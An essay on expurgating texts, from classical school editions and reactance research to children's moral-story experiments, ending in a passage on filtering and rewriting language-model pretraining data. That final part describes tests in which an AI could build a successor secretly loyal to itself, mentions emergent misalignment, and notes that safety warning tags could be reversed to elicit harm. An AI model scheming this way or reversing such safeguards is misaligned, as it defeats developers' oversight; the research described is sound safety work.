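- **Preparations.** Cut or reuse whatever was there only to lead up to the event, such as David's staying in Jerusalem.
- **Consequences.** Remove what the event caused, or give it a new cause that is strong enough to produce it.
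- **Places, numbers and survivors.** Follow each character from scene to scene. David needs a journey to Rabbah, and ten servants cannot become three.
- **Knowledge and feelings.** Ask what each character now knows and wants. A Herod who wishes John dead needs some new reason to grieve.
- **Later mentions.** Look in speeches, lists, family trees and any explanation the author attaches to the story, including mentions that use no names.
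- **A fresh reader.** Give the result to somebody who has never read the original and cannot fill its gaps from memory.

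## How readers notice editing, and what they conclude from it

Readers can detect an edit from a contradiction, such as David's missing journey to Rabbah, only if they stop to wonder about it. Others learn of an edit because the editor marked the place, or because they later come across the original. How they find out affects what they conclude. Readers who see a row of asterisks know that an editor took something out, but they have to find the original to see exactly what the editor wanted to keep from them.

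### Editors who mark their changes

In the 1670s the duc de Montausier, who was in charge of educating Louis XIV's heir, the Dauphin, started a series of Latin classics for him, directed by the scholar Pierre-Daniel Huet. The name of the series, *ad usum Delphini* ("for the Dauphin's use"), later became a French term for expurgated books in general. Munari found in *La Collezione ad usum Delphini di Huet e Montausier (1674-1730)* that the series hardly deserved this, since only the Horace, of the 64 volumes, really lost anything. The editors usually replaced an indecent passage with asterisks and printed it at the back of the volume, and they made no cuts without warning the reader. Some hid the passages in the word index, and some left the original text intact and cut only the simpler Latin paraphrase beside it.

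The Roman poet Martial was difficult for editors because so many of his short satirical poems are obscene. According to a bookseller's note on AbeBooks, there are 151 of these, and the Dauphin's edition (Paris, 1680) placed them at the end, before the index. In a 1701 Amsterdam printing they fill 55 pages, and a Latin note there explains that the editor included them so that certain fussy people would not find anything missing.

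The fussy people were presumably adult scholars. Munari thinks the editors knew they were serving both a boy who needed protecting and educated men who wanted the whole text. The appendix satisfied the men, but the boy could still find the removed passages by turning to the back.

Byron made fun of expurgated editions in the first canto of *Don Juan*. Juan's mother has him taught from an edition whose learned editors remove the "grosser parts" and then, out of pity for the mutilated poet, print them all together in an appendix, "Which saves, in fact, the trouble of an index". In a footnote, Byron insisted that there was, or had been, such an edition of Martial.

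He may have used the series himself as a schoolboy at Harrow, James Morwood suggests in a chapter of *Expurgating the Classics*, a collection edited by Stephen Harrison and Christopher Stray. According to a review of *Expurgating the Classics* (2013), Morwood also describes the Dauphin's Catullus of 1685, which moved the obscene passages to the back and annotated them generously. A boy whose copy still had those pages got the most help with the lines he was not supposed to read.

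None of this shows how many boys looked. In the poem, Juan is having an affair with a married woman by the time he is sixteen, so his mother's precautions have failed, but this is fiction. The real Dauphin is no better as evidence. His lessons ended when he married in 1680, the year his edition of Martial came out. Munari quotes a memoir saying that Montausier's methods gave the Dauphin such a distaste for books that he resolved never to open one once he was his own master, and kept his word. Montausier also beat him, and the beatings probably contributed more to that distaste than the asterisks did.

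Other editors marked a passage by leaving it in a language that some readers couldn't follow. Pearse (2008), in *ancient obscenity and the world wide web*, praises an old translation of Roman epigrams into English that softened some poems and left the filthiest in Latin. He writes that nothing was missing, yet the reader was protected. He admits that this gave generations of schoolboys a reason to look up the naughty words, but offers no evidence that they did.

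The Loeb Classical Library, which prints Greek and Latin texts with an English translation on the facing page, used similar methods in the early twentieth century. It left some offensive passages untranslated and translated others into a language other than English. Philip Lawton, another contributor to *Expurgating the Classics*, concludes that only readers with a classical education, who were mostly men, could follow those passages. Other readers could see where the English stopped, and could reasonably conclude that the editors trusted some readers more than others.

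According to a Twitter post by Spencer, pupils in Japan after the Second World War had to black out militarist, ultranationalist and anti-Western passages in their own textbooks, in a process that the American occupation forces largely led. *Censored Elementary Textbook*, by Occupied Japan 1945 - 1952, includes a photograph of an elementary reader in which "several dozen tanks" has been changed to "several dozen bicycles", and "battleship" has been blacked out and replaced with "cargo ship".

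A child who inks out a sentence has to find it first, and probably rereads it. The child also knows that the school was teaching that sentence until recently. The child might conclude that the teachers had been wrong, or that they would teach whatever the people in power required. A child who concluded the second would have reason to doubt their other lessons too. We can't learn from the inked pages which conclusion pupils drew, or whether most of them thought about it at all.

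But the occupation authorities had less reason than Bowdler to worry that readers would notice their edits. They wanted Japanese children to stop believing what the old textbooks had taught, and a pupil who saw the tanks replaced with bicycles learned at least that the new authorities rejected the original sentence. Printing new books without comment would have been tidier, but pupils would have had to work out for themselves that the old ones were wrong.

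### Clues in the text

Even when an editor wants a change to go unnoticed, the remaining text can let readers work out the original. Some polite versions of the old English song "The Crabfish" replace a rude word with one that doesn't rhyme. In one, children fetch a looking glass to see the crayfish that bit their mother's "a-face", and listeners can guess the missing word at once because it should rhyme with "glass". Automatic filters on internet message boards have accidentally produced the same effect by turning "classic" into "clbuttic", which lets readers work out which word the filter was set to replace.

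In both cases the surrounding text makes the missing word easy to predict, and a language model might recover it too. Most traces are less informative. The napkins that Bowdler left in the porter's speech may puzzle a reader, but nobody could infer from them that the original described a farmer sweating in hell.

Readers can also notice a gap but mistake its cause. *Expurgating the Classics* mentions a 1913 Loeb edition that printed an expurgated poem by Catullus as a "fragment". Because so much ancient poetry survives only in pieces, an ordinary reader would have assumed the rest was lost and would not have blamed the editor.

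A smooth replacement may leave no visible gap. Gail Trimble, who writes about editions of Catullus in the same collection, found that one way to clean up a love poem to a young man called Juventius was to replace his name with *puella*, the Latin for "girl". A reader who sees only this version has no reason to suspect a change and comes away with a false belief about whom Catullus loved. Asterisks would have looked worse, but they would have misled the reader less because they show that something was removed.

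### Readers who look for the original

Thomas James, the first librarian of the Bodleian Library in Oxford, had a professional interest in what editors had removed. In 1627, seven years after he resigned, he published *Index generalis librorum prohibitorum à pontificiis*, a list of the books the Catholic Church had prohibited and the editions it had expurgated or intended to expurgate. According to the title page, he designed it specially for the curators of the Bodleian.

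James was a clergyman of the Church of England, so he was hardly asking Oxford to obey the ban. He does not explain in his title how the curators should use the list, but a Protestant library could use it to find books that Catholic censors had thought worth suppressing, and to avoid buying expurgated copies, which can look complete on the shelf. The list would also have suited James's other work. He had spent years making subject catalogues for students, as Davis recounts in *Problems in the Life of a University Librarian* (1970), and had wanted to open a separate library for undergraduates.

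The censors had caused this problem themselves. To get printers in different countries to make the same cuts, the Church had to tell them what to cut, and its instructions were just as useful to anyone who wanted the complete book. Catholics wanted the complete books too. Munari describes collections of Protestant works and unexpurgated editions that formed during the Counter-Reformation, some in convents and papal embassies, despite the expense and danger of owning them.

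A reader who finds the original does not always think worse of the editor. Penguin published Paul Turner's translation of *Daphnis and Chloe*, an ancient Greek romance, in 1956. In 1960 the company won its obscenity trial over *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and in 1968 it published an unexpurgated version of Turner's translation. Someone who owned both versions could reasonably attribute much of the difference to the law.

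James, the owners of the forbidden collections and the buyer of two Penguins all sought out books and had some means of getting them. A child with one school edition usually has neither the motive nor the means. Psychologists have run experiments to find out whether a restriction can create the motive.

### Whether restriction makes people want something more

Psychologists use the term "reactance" for the urge to recover a freedom that someone has taken away or threatened. The theory predicts that banning something makes it more attractive. The novelist Upton Sinclair evidently believed this. When Boston authorities banned his novel *Oil!* over a short motel scene, he had 150 copies made as a publicity stunt, with the nine offending pages blacked out.

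In 1972 Dade County, Florida, which includes Miami, banned detergents containing phosphates, and residents began hoarding them or smuggling them in from neighbouring counties. In one of the best-known tests of reactance, the researcher Michael Mazis asked people in Miami and in Tampa, where there was no ban, how well phosphate detergents cleaned clothes. The Miami residents rated them more highly. The paper *Counterfinality* describes the study and offers an explanation other than reactance, which is that people judge a product more effective when using it works against another of their goals. The comparison is also weakened because people were not assigned to the two cities at random. Residents who had driven to another county for detergent also had a reason to believe it was worth the trip.

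Laboratory experiments avoid these problems but measure less. *Taming the white bear* reports a pilot study in which 181 students received candy. Some were told not to eat it, others were told to eat it, and the rest were given no instruction. Students forbidden to eat the candy rated their loss of freedom at 6.81 on a nine-point scale, against 5.80 for those given no instruction, a moderate difference. Students told to eat it felt no less free to eat other things than those given no instruction. If this holds for books, pupils will resent "don't read that chapter" more than "read this version", even when both keep the same chapter from them. But the students rated how restricted they felt, not how much they wanted the candy.

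People may resent a restriction almost as much when there is a good reason for it. In an experiment with 57 people, *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* found average reactance scores of 3.78 when the restriction was legitimate and 3.84 when it was not, compared with 2.19 when there was none. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a sensible preface may not prevent all annoyance at editing.

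The effect does not always appear. *Turning Restriction Into Change* presented people with an environmental initiative that was either voluntary or mandatory. The two mandatory versions produced slightly more reactance than the voluntary one, but neither difference was statistically significant, and people were no more inclined to act against the initiative when it was mandatory.

The theory predicts some of this variation. According to the research review in *Analysis and Psychoeducational Implications of the Behavior Factor During the COVID-19 Emergency*, reactance is stronger when people value the freedom they have lost and when they lose several freedoms at once, and it declines with age. A twelve-year-old who never wanted to read *Macbeth* will not mind much if a teacher skips the porter's scene, but might mind more if the teacher skips a page that the whole class is whispering about.

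People can also react against whoever imposed the restriction. *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames* lists disparaging the source of the threat as one possible result of reactance. This may be worse than curiosity for an editor who wants to teach a lesson, because a reader who comes to despise the editor may reject the moral too, while one who only looks up a deleted scene may still accept the rest of the book.

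None of these studies gave anyone an edited story. A closer test would give some readers a story with a marked gap and others the same story with the gap smoothed over, then record who looked for the original and what each group thought of the editor. The participants, and the residents of Miami, also knew about the restriction. This limits how far the findings apply to books, because readers must notice an edit before they can feel reactance to it.

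### Readers who never find out

The publisher of Ray Bradbury's *Fahrenheit 451*, a novel about a society that burns books, sold an expurgated edition to students for about a dozen years before anyone told Bradbury. He then persuaded the publisher to restore the text. Some students may have noticed the cuts and said nothing, but if many had noticed, Bradbury would very likely have heard sooner.

Editing is even harder to notice in school anthologies. In *Expurgating the Classics*, T. J. Leary points out that Martial wrote too much for a class to read in full, so the editors of Victorian school editions had to select poems anyway. A pupil can't tell which poems the editor dropped for length and which for decency. The omissions don't look suspicious, because readers expect a selection to leave things out.

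Probably only a small proportion of children noticed a smooth edit in a book they read once, though the true figure is unknown. Histories of expurgation give the opposite impression because they depend on readers like Byron, who noticed the editing and wrote about it. These histories also draw on a biased sample of edits, since they can include only those that someone discovered.

Editors are less secure than they seem when few readers notice a change, because one person with both versions can tell everyone else. An edit can escape almost every reader for years and then suddenly become public. Most children would never have spotted the changes to Roald Dahl's books, but once the Telegraph reported them, people who had not opened a Dahl book in decades had opinions about them.

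### Whether telling readers reduces distrust

Editors who announce their changes risk making readers curious, but hiding the changes risks a worse reaction if someone finds out, because readers then resent both the change and the concealment. A reader who discovers one hidden change also can't know how many others there are.

The evidence that openness helps is suggestive at best. Most of Gribben's students chose his edited *Huckleberry Finn* knowing what he had changed, but he was their professor, which may have influenced them. His openness did not prevent the public uproar, but because he hadn't hidden the change, his critics argued about whether it was right and could not accuse him of deception.

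Editors can also choose how much to tell readers about their cuts. Bowdler announced on his title page that he had left things out, but he did not mark the places in the text. A family knew it was buying a book with cuts, but a child reading *Othello* had no asterisks showing where they were. The Dauphin's editors told readers where each cut was and then printed the missing words. The women in Emily Dickinson's Shakespeare club understood the difference between marked and unmarked text, and wanted no marks in their copies.

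For most edited stories, Bowdler's kind of notice seems the better choice. It gives adults enough information to decide whether to trust the edition, without showing children where the edits are. It works best when the original is easy to get, because a suspicious reader can then check what the editor did. It would not have suited the Japanese textbooks, because pupils had already read the passages and needed to know which ones their teachers no longer endorsed.

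## Whether edited exemplars change conduct: experiments with readers

An edited story can make sense and satisfy its readers without making them behave better. The Victorians had no way to check whether their edits changed conduct, but psychologists now test this by reading different versions of a story to similar groups of children and then giving every child the same chance to lie or to share. In several of these experiments, the researchers edited the story themselves, changing its ending or its hero.

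### The cherry tree

In the best-known of these stories, the young George Washington cuts down his father's cherry tree. He admits it when his father asks, and his father praises him for telling the truth. Parson Weems, an early biographer of Washington, published the story, which historians generally regard as invented.

*Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (Lee, Talwar and colleagues, 2014) tested 268 Canadian children aged three to seven. Each child sat facing away from a table and guessed toys from their sounds. The experimenter then put down a toy whose sound gave no clue, told the child not to turn round, and left the room for a minute. Hidden cameras showed that 198 children peeked. The experimenter came back, covered the toy, read the child a story, and asked whether the child had looked.

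Some children heard the story of the cherry tree. Others heard "Pinocchio", whose nose grows when he lies, or "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", in which the wolf eats the boy and his sheep. A control group heard "The Tortoise and the Hare", which has nothing to do with lying. The researchers had predicted that all three moral stories would promote honesty, but only the cherry tree story did. *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* (Sai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the children who had peeked confessed after hearing it, compared with around 30 percent of those in the control group. Kang Lee, who led the Canadian study, told Inside Science that people think moral stories promote certain behaviour but "we cannot really take them for granted".

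Lee and colleagues estimate that hearing the cherry tree story reduced lying by about 18 percent, which they call modest. They also write that children who heard it were more than three times less likely to lie, but that figure is a ratio of odds, which makes the effect look larger than it was.

They suspected the story worked because it shows honesty being rewarded, while the other two show lying being punished. To test this, they changed the ending and read the new version to 60 more children. This time George denies cutting down the tree. His father finds out, takes away his axe and says he is very disappointed. The children who heard this version did not confess significantly more often than the control group.

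This is the closest the experiments come to testing an edited exemplar, but the edit changed two things. George loses his reward, and he also no longer confesses, so the children had no example of someone owning up. A version in which he confesses and his father punishes him anyway would have separated the effects of these changes. The researchers compared each version with "The Tortoise and the Hare" but reported no direct comparison between the two versions, and they recruited the second group of children separately.

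The final question may also not have fit the edited story. After the original story, the experimenter asked the children to be like George Washington and tell the truth. Lee and colleagues say they changed only the story for the second version. If that is literally true, they asked children to be like a boy who had just lied, an editing lapse much like Luke's desert in the middle of a city. They may well have adjusted the request without saying so.

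The experiment suggests that an exemplar can work without being true. But nobody told the children that the episode was probably invented, and a child who later learns that a famous story about honesty was made up might think less of its lesson.

### Attempts to repeat the result

The closest replication with both endings was done in Romania, where 296 children aged three to six played the same guessing game (Butean 2020, *Deception and attitudes toward deception*). The researchers kept the cherry tree but replaced Washington with "the Prince", a kind of hero the children often met in stories. In one version the prince confesses and his father is happy, and in the other he lies and his father is disappointed. The experimenter asked the children to be like the honest prince, or not to be like the lying one.

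Neither version made a detectable difference. Of the 222 children who peeked and gave a clear answer, 109 confessed and 113 lied. Only age predicted whether a child lied, with older children lying more. The study had more children per story than the Canadian one, so its null result is some evidence against an effect.

Butean also asked the children what a boy or girl who spilled water on the carpet would do. Of those who answered, 86 percent said the child would tell their mother, and three quarters of those asked about the consequences expected something unpleasant, usually punishment. These answers were unrelated to whether the children had lied about the toy. Many of them evidently knew what a good child was supposed to do and did something else, which is discouraging for editors who expect readers to follow a moral once they understand it.

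Two Chinese studies had better results. In *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour*, Liang, Wang and Zhou (2025) used the Washington story with children aged seven to eleven. They classed as honest 79 percent of the children who heard it and 43 percent of the control group. But they counted every child who had not peeked as honest, and the children had decided whether to peek before hearing a story. If the Washington group happened to contain more obedient children, it would have scored higher even if the story had no effect.

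Liang and colleagues then read 50 more children the version in which George lies, and classed 60 percent of them as honest. They concluded that this ending had no significant effect. But 60 percent is almost exactly halfway between the rates for the other two groups, so it is safer to say the new ending may have weakened the story than to say it made the story useless.

Sai and colleagues counted only confessions, and they used Chinese stories with 108 children aged five and six. In one, Guo Moruo admits to his uncle that he picked some flowers, and his uncle praises him. Thirteen of the 36 children who heard it confessed. Only five of 36 confessed after a story in which Sima Guang's father punishes him for falsely claiming to have discovered an easy way to peel walnuts, and three of 36 after a story about practising with a sword. The groups were small, but the gap is wide. The endings may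 not explain all of it, because Guo Moruo had broken a rule and had to answer for it, just as the children did, while Sima Guang's lie was a boast.

A Turkish study found almost the reverse. Aydin (2024), in *Do Stories About Lying and Honesty Reduce Lie-Telling Behaviors in Children?*, objected that the earlier experimenters had told the story after the child peeked, just before the question. Aydin told it before the game began, to 176 children aged four and five, and gave the control group no story. "Pinocchio" significantly reduced lying, but "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" and a story about the rewards of honesty did not.

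| Children | Experimenter asked them to copy the honest hero | Story rewarding honesty | Story punishing a liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, ages 3–7 | Yes | More confessions | No clear effect |
| Romania, ages 3–6 | Yes | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| China, ages 7–11 | Yes | More honesty, except at age 11 | No clear effect |
| China, ages 5–6 | No | More confessions | No clear effect |
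| Turkey, ages 4–5 | No | No clear effect | Less lying after "Pinocchio" only |

### What made the story work when it did

The request to imitate Washington may have had more effect than the story. The Canadian researchers told the control group only to tell the truth, while the children who heard about Washington got both a story and an instruction to imitate him. *An assessment of when moral stories promote children's honesty* (Ding, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this possibility with 383 children aged three to six. Stories rewarding honesty made children more honest only when the experimenter encouraged the children to be like the hero.

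If that were the whole explanation, the story about the Romanian prince should have worked and the one about Guo Moruo should have failed. Sai and colleagues suggest instead that the hero may have to be a real person, since the studies that found no effect had used a prince or animals. This is a guess from a handful of cases, and a three-year-old in Canada is unlikely to have been impressed by Washington's career. Differences between countries might also matter, but with only one or two studies in each, nobody can separate the effect of the country from the effects of the story and the procedure.

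Another possibility is that the story only tells children that this particular adult will be pleased if they confess. Lee and colleagues point out that young children want to please adults and that George's father approves of him. In Sai and colleagues' second experiment, the experimenter told one group outright that she would be happy if they told the truth, and five of 35 peekers confessed. Another group heard the same promise after the story of Guo Moruo, and 13 of 35 confessed. So the promise alone did not have the same effect as the promise with the story. Perhaps an example of an adult forgiving someone convinced children more than an adult saying she would. But the longer session might also explain the difference, because the children who got only the promise heard no neutral story to fill the extra time.

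Rousseau's suspicion that children side with whoever wins the fable would also fit the Canadian and Chinese results. George and Guo Moruo are honest and benefit from it, whereas the stories about punishment have no honest winner and the only character to identify with is the liar. The suspicion doesn't fit the Turkish results, because those children did best with Pinocchio.

In all these games, children lost very little by confessing. In *Temporary, inconsistent, and null effects of a moral story and instruction*, Sauter, Stocco and colleagues (2019) tested the cherry tree story and the request to imitate George on children who could earn more by lying about their answers to maths problems than by reporting them truthfully. The story's effect was temporary or inconsistent in some children and absent in others. Rewarding accurate reports consistently improved honesty. An editor can put a reward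 into a story, but this result suggests that children attend more to the rewards they actually get.

Brief moral prompts have had disappointing results elsewhere. Verschuere (2018) combined results from 19 repetitions of an experiment in which a moral reminder had seemed to reduce cheating. Among 4,674 participants, those who got the reminder reported solving slightly more puzzles than those who got a neutral one. This suggests more cheating, if anything, but the difference was small enough to be chance. A reminder isn't a story, but these findings are a reason not to conclude much from the Canadian result alone.

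### Changing people into animals

Editors often give a moral story an animal hero to make it more appealing to children. *Do storybooks with anthropomorphized animal characters promote prosocial behaviors in young children?* (Larsen, Lee and Ganea, 2018) tested the opposite change, redrawing the animals in the picture book *Little Raccoon Learns to Share* as people. Children aged four to six who heard the human version were more likely to share their stickers than those who heard the animal version.

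Russell and Cain point out in *The Animals in Moral Tales* that the sample was narrow. The children had links to a city university or a science centre, and their families were comparatively well off. The analysis also included only children who could answer questions about the story. That is a reasonable way to exclude those who weren't listening, but it can distort the comparison if one version is harder to follow. Other research has found that children understand a story less well when its pictures show animals behaving like people.

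Russell and Cain used the same raccoon story and redrawn pictures with 179 children aged three to seven at rural schools in north-west England, mostly in poorer areas. Each child chose ten stickers as a reward and could secretly put some in an envelope for other children. After hearing a story and retelling it, the child received ten more stickers and could again give some away.

Children who heard the human sharing story gave an average of 2.4 stickers before it and 3.4 afterwards. With the animal version, the average rose from 1.8 to 2.3. The statistical analysis found no effect of the hero's species. The larger rise after the human story resembles Larsen's result, but individual children varied so much that the difference could easily be chance. Giving went up in every group, including those whose story had nothing to do with sharing. The children already had ten stickers by the second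 round of giving, which may have made the next ten easier to give away.

In an experiment at the National University of Singapore, described in the university's *Tails of truth* (2025), more than 200 children aged three to six heard the cherry tree story with George as a boy, an elephant or a rat. The human George made three- and four-year-olds more honest than the animals did. The rat, which children disliked, was less effective than the boy. The hero's species made no difference among five- and six-year-olds.

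These results give an editor some reason not to turn human characters into animals in stories for very young children. Otherwise, the case against animals is weak. Russell and Cain mention an experiment in which Chinese children shared more after hearing animal stories about generosity, whether or not the stories ended well for the generous character.

### Taking the fault out of a character

Russell and Cain also needed a version of the raccoon book that didn't mention sharing, so they edited the original. The original says that Little Raccoon was very selfish and that her favourite word was "mine". Their version says that she was very active and that her favourite word was "busy". In the passage where she picks flowers, they changed "didn't share" to "didn't stop". They kept the pictures and most of the text.

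An editor might remove a fault from an otherwise likeable character in this way, but doing so can defeat the editor's purpose. Little Raccoon has to overcome her selfishness, so a version without it has no lesson about sharing. Bowdler did something similar on a smaller scale when he gave Prince Hal less to repent of.

In the main analysis, children who heard about the selfish raccoon or the selfish girl gave away no more stickers than those who heard about the busy ones. One of the later analyses found that children who heard the sharing stories gave away slightly more, an average of 2.9 stickers against 2.2, but the difference was barely statistically significant and the other analyses did not support it.

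When the children retold the story, 87 percent mentioned its theme at least once. Russell and Cain expected those who mentioned sharing most often to give the most, but found no such relation. As with the Romanian children who knew that a good child confesses, remembering the lesson did not mean acting on it.

None of these experiments compared an honest account of an admired person's life with a version that left out a real fault, and none compared how children responded to a clumsy edit and a smooth one. The altered stories were short and, apart from possible confusion over which George to imitate, coherent. So the experiments don't show how much a contradiction or a missing motive weakens a lesson.

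### Rewarding the good and punishing the bad

Editors have usually changed endings to make wrongdoers suffer. Bowdler wanted the Duke to banish Angelo, and Campe sank a second ship so that Robinson would come home poor. The experiments provide little evidence that this improves readers. Stories that punish a liar had no clear effect in Canada, Romania or China, and in Turkey only one of the two stories had a clear effect. An editor with room for one change would do better to add a character who behaves well and is glad of it, though the Romanian and Turkish results make even that uncertain.

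But Campe mainly wanted to keep children from copying a runaway, and the experimenters did not read anyone a story in which a liar prospers. The closest they came was the control condition in Singapore, in which George chooses not to confess. According to Sai and colleagues, the older children who heard this version still confessed at such a high rate that the versions with an honest George could hardly raise it. Plato would have expected these children to follow the bad example, though one group of children is weak evidence against him.

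The children also heard their story only once, from an adult who questioned them a few minutes later. A family might read the same book fifty times, and any effect would have to appear on another day, when a child has broken a window and nobody has reminded them of the story. Repetition could strengthen a weak effect or weaken it further. Lee and colleagues left the question of lasting effects to later research, and so did Sai and colleagues eleven years afterwards.

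## Cutting, rewriting and adding text in language-model training

Researchers who train language models can repeat a lesson in millions of documents and then ask the model thousands of questions, whereas psychologists read each child a story once. These researchers have tried most of the older editors' methods. Some removed harmful text, rewrote it or marked it with warnings, and others added new stories and articles about good conduct.

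### Removing harmful pages

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) scored each page in a large collection of web pages for harm, from 0 for safe to 5 for the most harmful. Two automatic scorers read every page and the higher score counted, so the system was more likely to flag a harmless page than to miss a harmful one. Some of the scorers the researchers tested were too cautious. One gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses. The article had jokingly described the sun as a glowing ball that sends out radiation.

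They then trained small models, with 1.7 billion parameters, on different versions of the text. Each model also got ordinary chat training that included examples of refusing harmful requests, after which the models refused nearly all such requests. The researchers then trained them further on school maths problems. Even harmless training like this can weaken a model's habit of refusing, so the attack success rate afterwards gives some idea of how durable the habit was.

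| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after maths training |
|---|---|
| All pages, unedited | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages scored 0, plus rewritten pages scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals made from pages scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Cutting alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues explain that a model with no experience of harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Plutarch made a similar argument about poetry, which he thought young people should be taught to read critically rather than kept from reading.

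A five-point difference between two models would be weak evidence by itself, but a later experiment had a similar result. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues tested models straight after pretraining and found that the one trained only on safe pages was the least safe when it generated text in the usual way. Their study is not independent, because all five researchers had worked on *Safety Pretraining* and they reused its edited data.

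### Rewriting them

Maini and colleagues had the language model Llama 3.1 8B rewrite pages with scores from 1 to 3 to keep the information and explain what was harmful about it. They used twelve instructions to produce podcasts, classroom lessons and other formats, totaling about 100 billion tokens.

One of their examples starts from a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The page describes three Black victims, two still hanging and one on the ground, and mentions that such postcards were popular souvenirs, followed by an invitation to join the conversation. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the postcard, and a parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history and had to do with racism.

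The new version adds a moral judgement, but the passage that Maini and colleagues print omits the town, the date, the number of victims and the souvenirs. It also describes people "hanging from trees", although the original page does not mention trees. Llama probably added them because trees are common in other accounts of lynchings. A historian would call this a bad edit, but it may still be a good lesson, because it teaches a model what a decent adult says about such a picture.

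It is unclear whether rewriting preserves general knowledge. On a trivia test, the model trained on unedited pages answered 35.2 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 34.6 percent for the model trained only on safe pages and 33.0 percent for the model trained on both safe and rewritten pages. Sam and colleagues got a different result with the full set of edits, including refusals and warnings. Their model scored 12.7 percent when trained with the edited material from the start and 6.0 percent when trained only on safe pages.

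Maini and colleagues turned each of the worst pages into a conversation in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines and explains why. They did not try to keep the facts in those pages. For the moral education material, they had Llama rewrite these conversations as articles like those on an educational website. The articles shared little with the original pages except the subject.

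These later steps are therefore closer to writing new documents than to rewriting old ones, though an old page suggested the topic. An editor doing a true rewrite must keep to what the original reported, while a refusal only has to be a good one. In the table, strict rewriting lowered attack success from 43.8 to 33.6 percent, and material that was mostly new lowered it to 20.0 percent.

The table can't show which of these methods is best, because Maini and colleagues added each kind of text on top of the previous ones. It doesn't show what moral education would have done alone, or whether refusals would have helped as much without the rewritten pages. Maini and colleagues call moral education the largest gain, but their figures show a reduction of 5.1 points from adding moral education and 8.5 points from adding refusals.

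### Marking harmful passages with a warning

The same team also marked harmful passages and left them in place, as Bell's Shakespeare did with italics. They inserted a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content" throughout harmful pages, at about 5 percent of the positions, and never in safe ones. A model trained on these pages learns to predict this token wherever the text is turning harmful.

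The warning is useful when the model writes, even though the model never has to print it. At each step the program takes several possible continuations, checks the probability the model assigns to the warning coming next, and discards the half where that probability is higher. Using tags throughout pretraining, together with all the other edits, gave an attack success rate of about 8 percent after the maths training. Introducing the tags only in the later chat training gave a rate of about 30 percent.

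Marking a passage draws attention to it, which worried Emily Dickinson's friends. A developer has less reason to worry, because the developer's own program reads the marks. But someone else who controlled the model could presumably reverse the procedure and choose the continuations most likely to set off the warning.

Sam and colleagues tested when to introduce rewritten pages, refusals and warnings by first training models on only safe pages for 0, 20 or 60 percent of pretraining. When the program used the warnings to choose its words, introducing the material from the start worked best. When it generated text in the usual way, the models that started after 20 or 60 percent were the safest before any further training. The researchers report the results after the maths training less consistently, favouring 20 to 60 percent in their summary and 0 or 20 percent in the caption to their results.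 Starting at around 20 percent is compatible with both.

A model given explanations from the start was also better at answering harmless requests. Most of these differences depend on the method used to select the model's words, which has no obvious equivalent in a child. The results therefore may not support sheltering young children and explaining things later, an idea parents may like.

### Removing or adding text about AI

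Besides harmful web pages, developers worry that models may learn bad conduct from descriptions of badly behaved AI. To test this, Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and varied only the material about AI.

For one model, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, including stories about characters like HAL 9000, using a list of words that flagged more than 9 percent of the pretraining text. For two others, they kept all the original text and added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which an AI faces a serious choice and behaves either badly or well. Some were science fiction or plot summaries of films, but many were written as news articles, research papers or lectures. In the documents where the AI behaves well, it often considers the bad action first and explains why it won't take it.

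Each test question had two possible answers. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad answer. For the post-training figures, the researchers first told the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Pretraining text | Bad answers before post-training | Bad answers after post-training |
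|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Documents about bad AI added | 51% | 21% |
| Documents about good AI added | 9% | 9% |

Removing text helped in this study but did harm in *Safety Pretraining*. The two studies removed different kinds of text and tested different behaviour. A model may not recognise a criminal request if it has never read about crime, but it can choose an honest answer without having read about HAL.

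The benefit of removal may also be smaller than it looks. Each question had two answers, so a model with no preference would score about 50 percent, not far from the unedited model's 45. Tice and colleagues asked every question with the answers in both orders, and the order affected the unedited model most. A model that always picked the first answer would score exactly 50 percent, so part of the gap between 45 and 31 percent could reflect the effect of answer order rather than a preference for immoral answers.

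Adding good examples had a much larger effect, and the order of the answers can't explain a fall to 9 percent. The documents closely resembled the test, because the researchers had written them around 2,671 of the questions, with nearly 3,000 documents about a good AI for each question. They wrote no documents for another 1,503 questions, drawn from a textbook on AI safety. On these the rate still fell from 40 to 6 percent, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. The documents about bad AI had no effect on the textbook questions.

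After post-training, the model whose training had included text about bad AI throughout gave fewer bad answers than the unedited model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct makes that conduct easier to target in post-training. But when they added the bad examples only during midtraining, the model gave bad answers 42 percent of the time after post-training, compared with 34 percent for the unedited model.

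A model given good examples only in an extra stage covering the last 1 percent of its training did about as well after post-training as one given them throughout. Developers can therefore try out a set of documents without retraining a whole model. Scores on general tests of ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. The good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

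### The same documents in OpenAI's model

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI reused Tice and colleagues' documents in experiments on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one version of the model on 230,000 documents about good AI, another on 230,000 about bad AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and other problems. They left out safety training so that it could not hide the effect of the documents.

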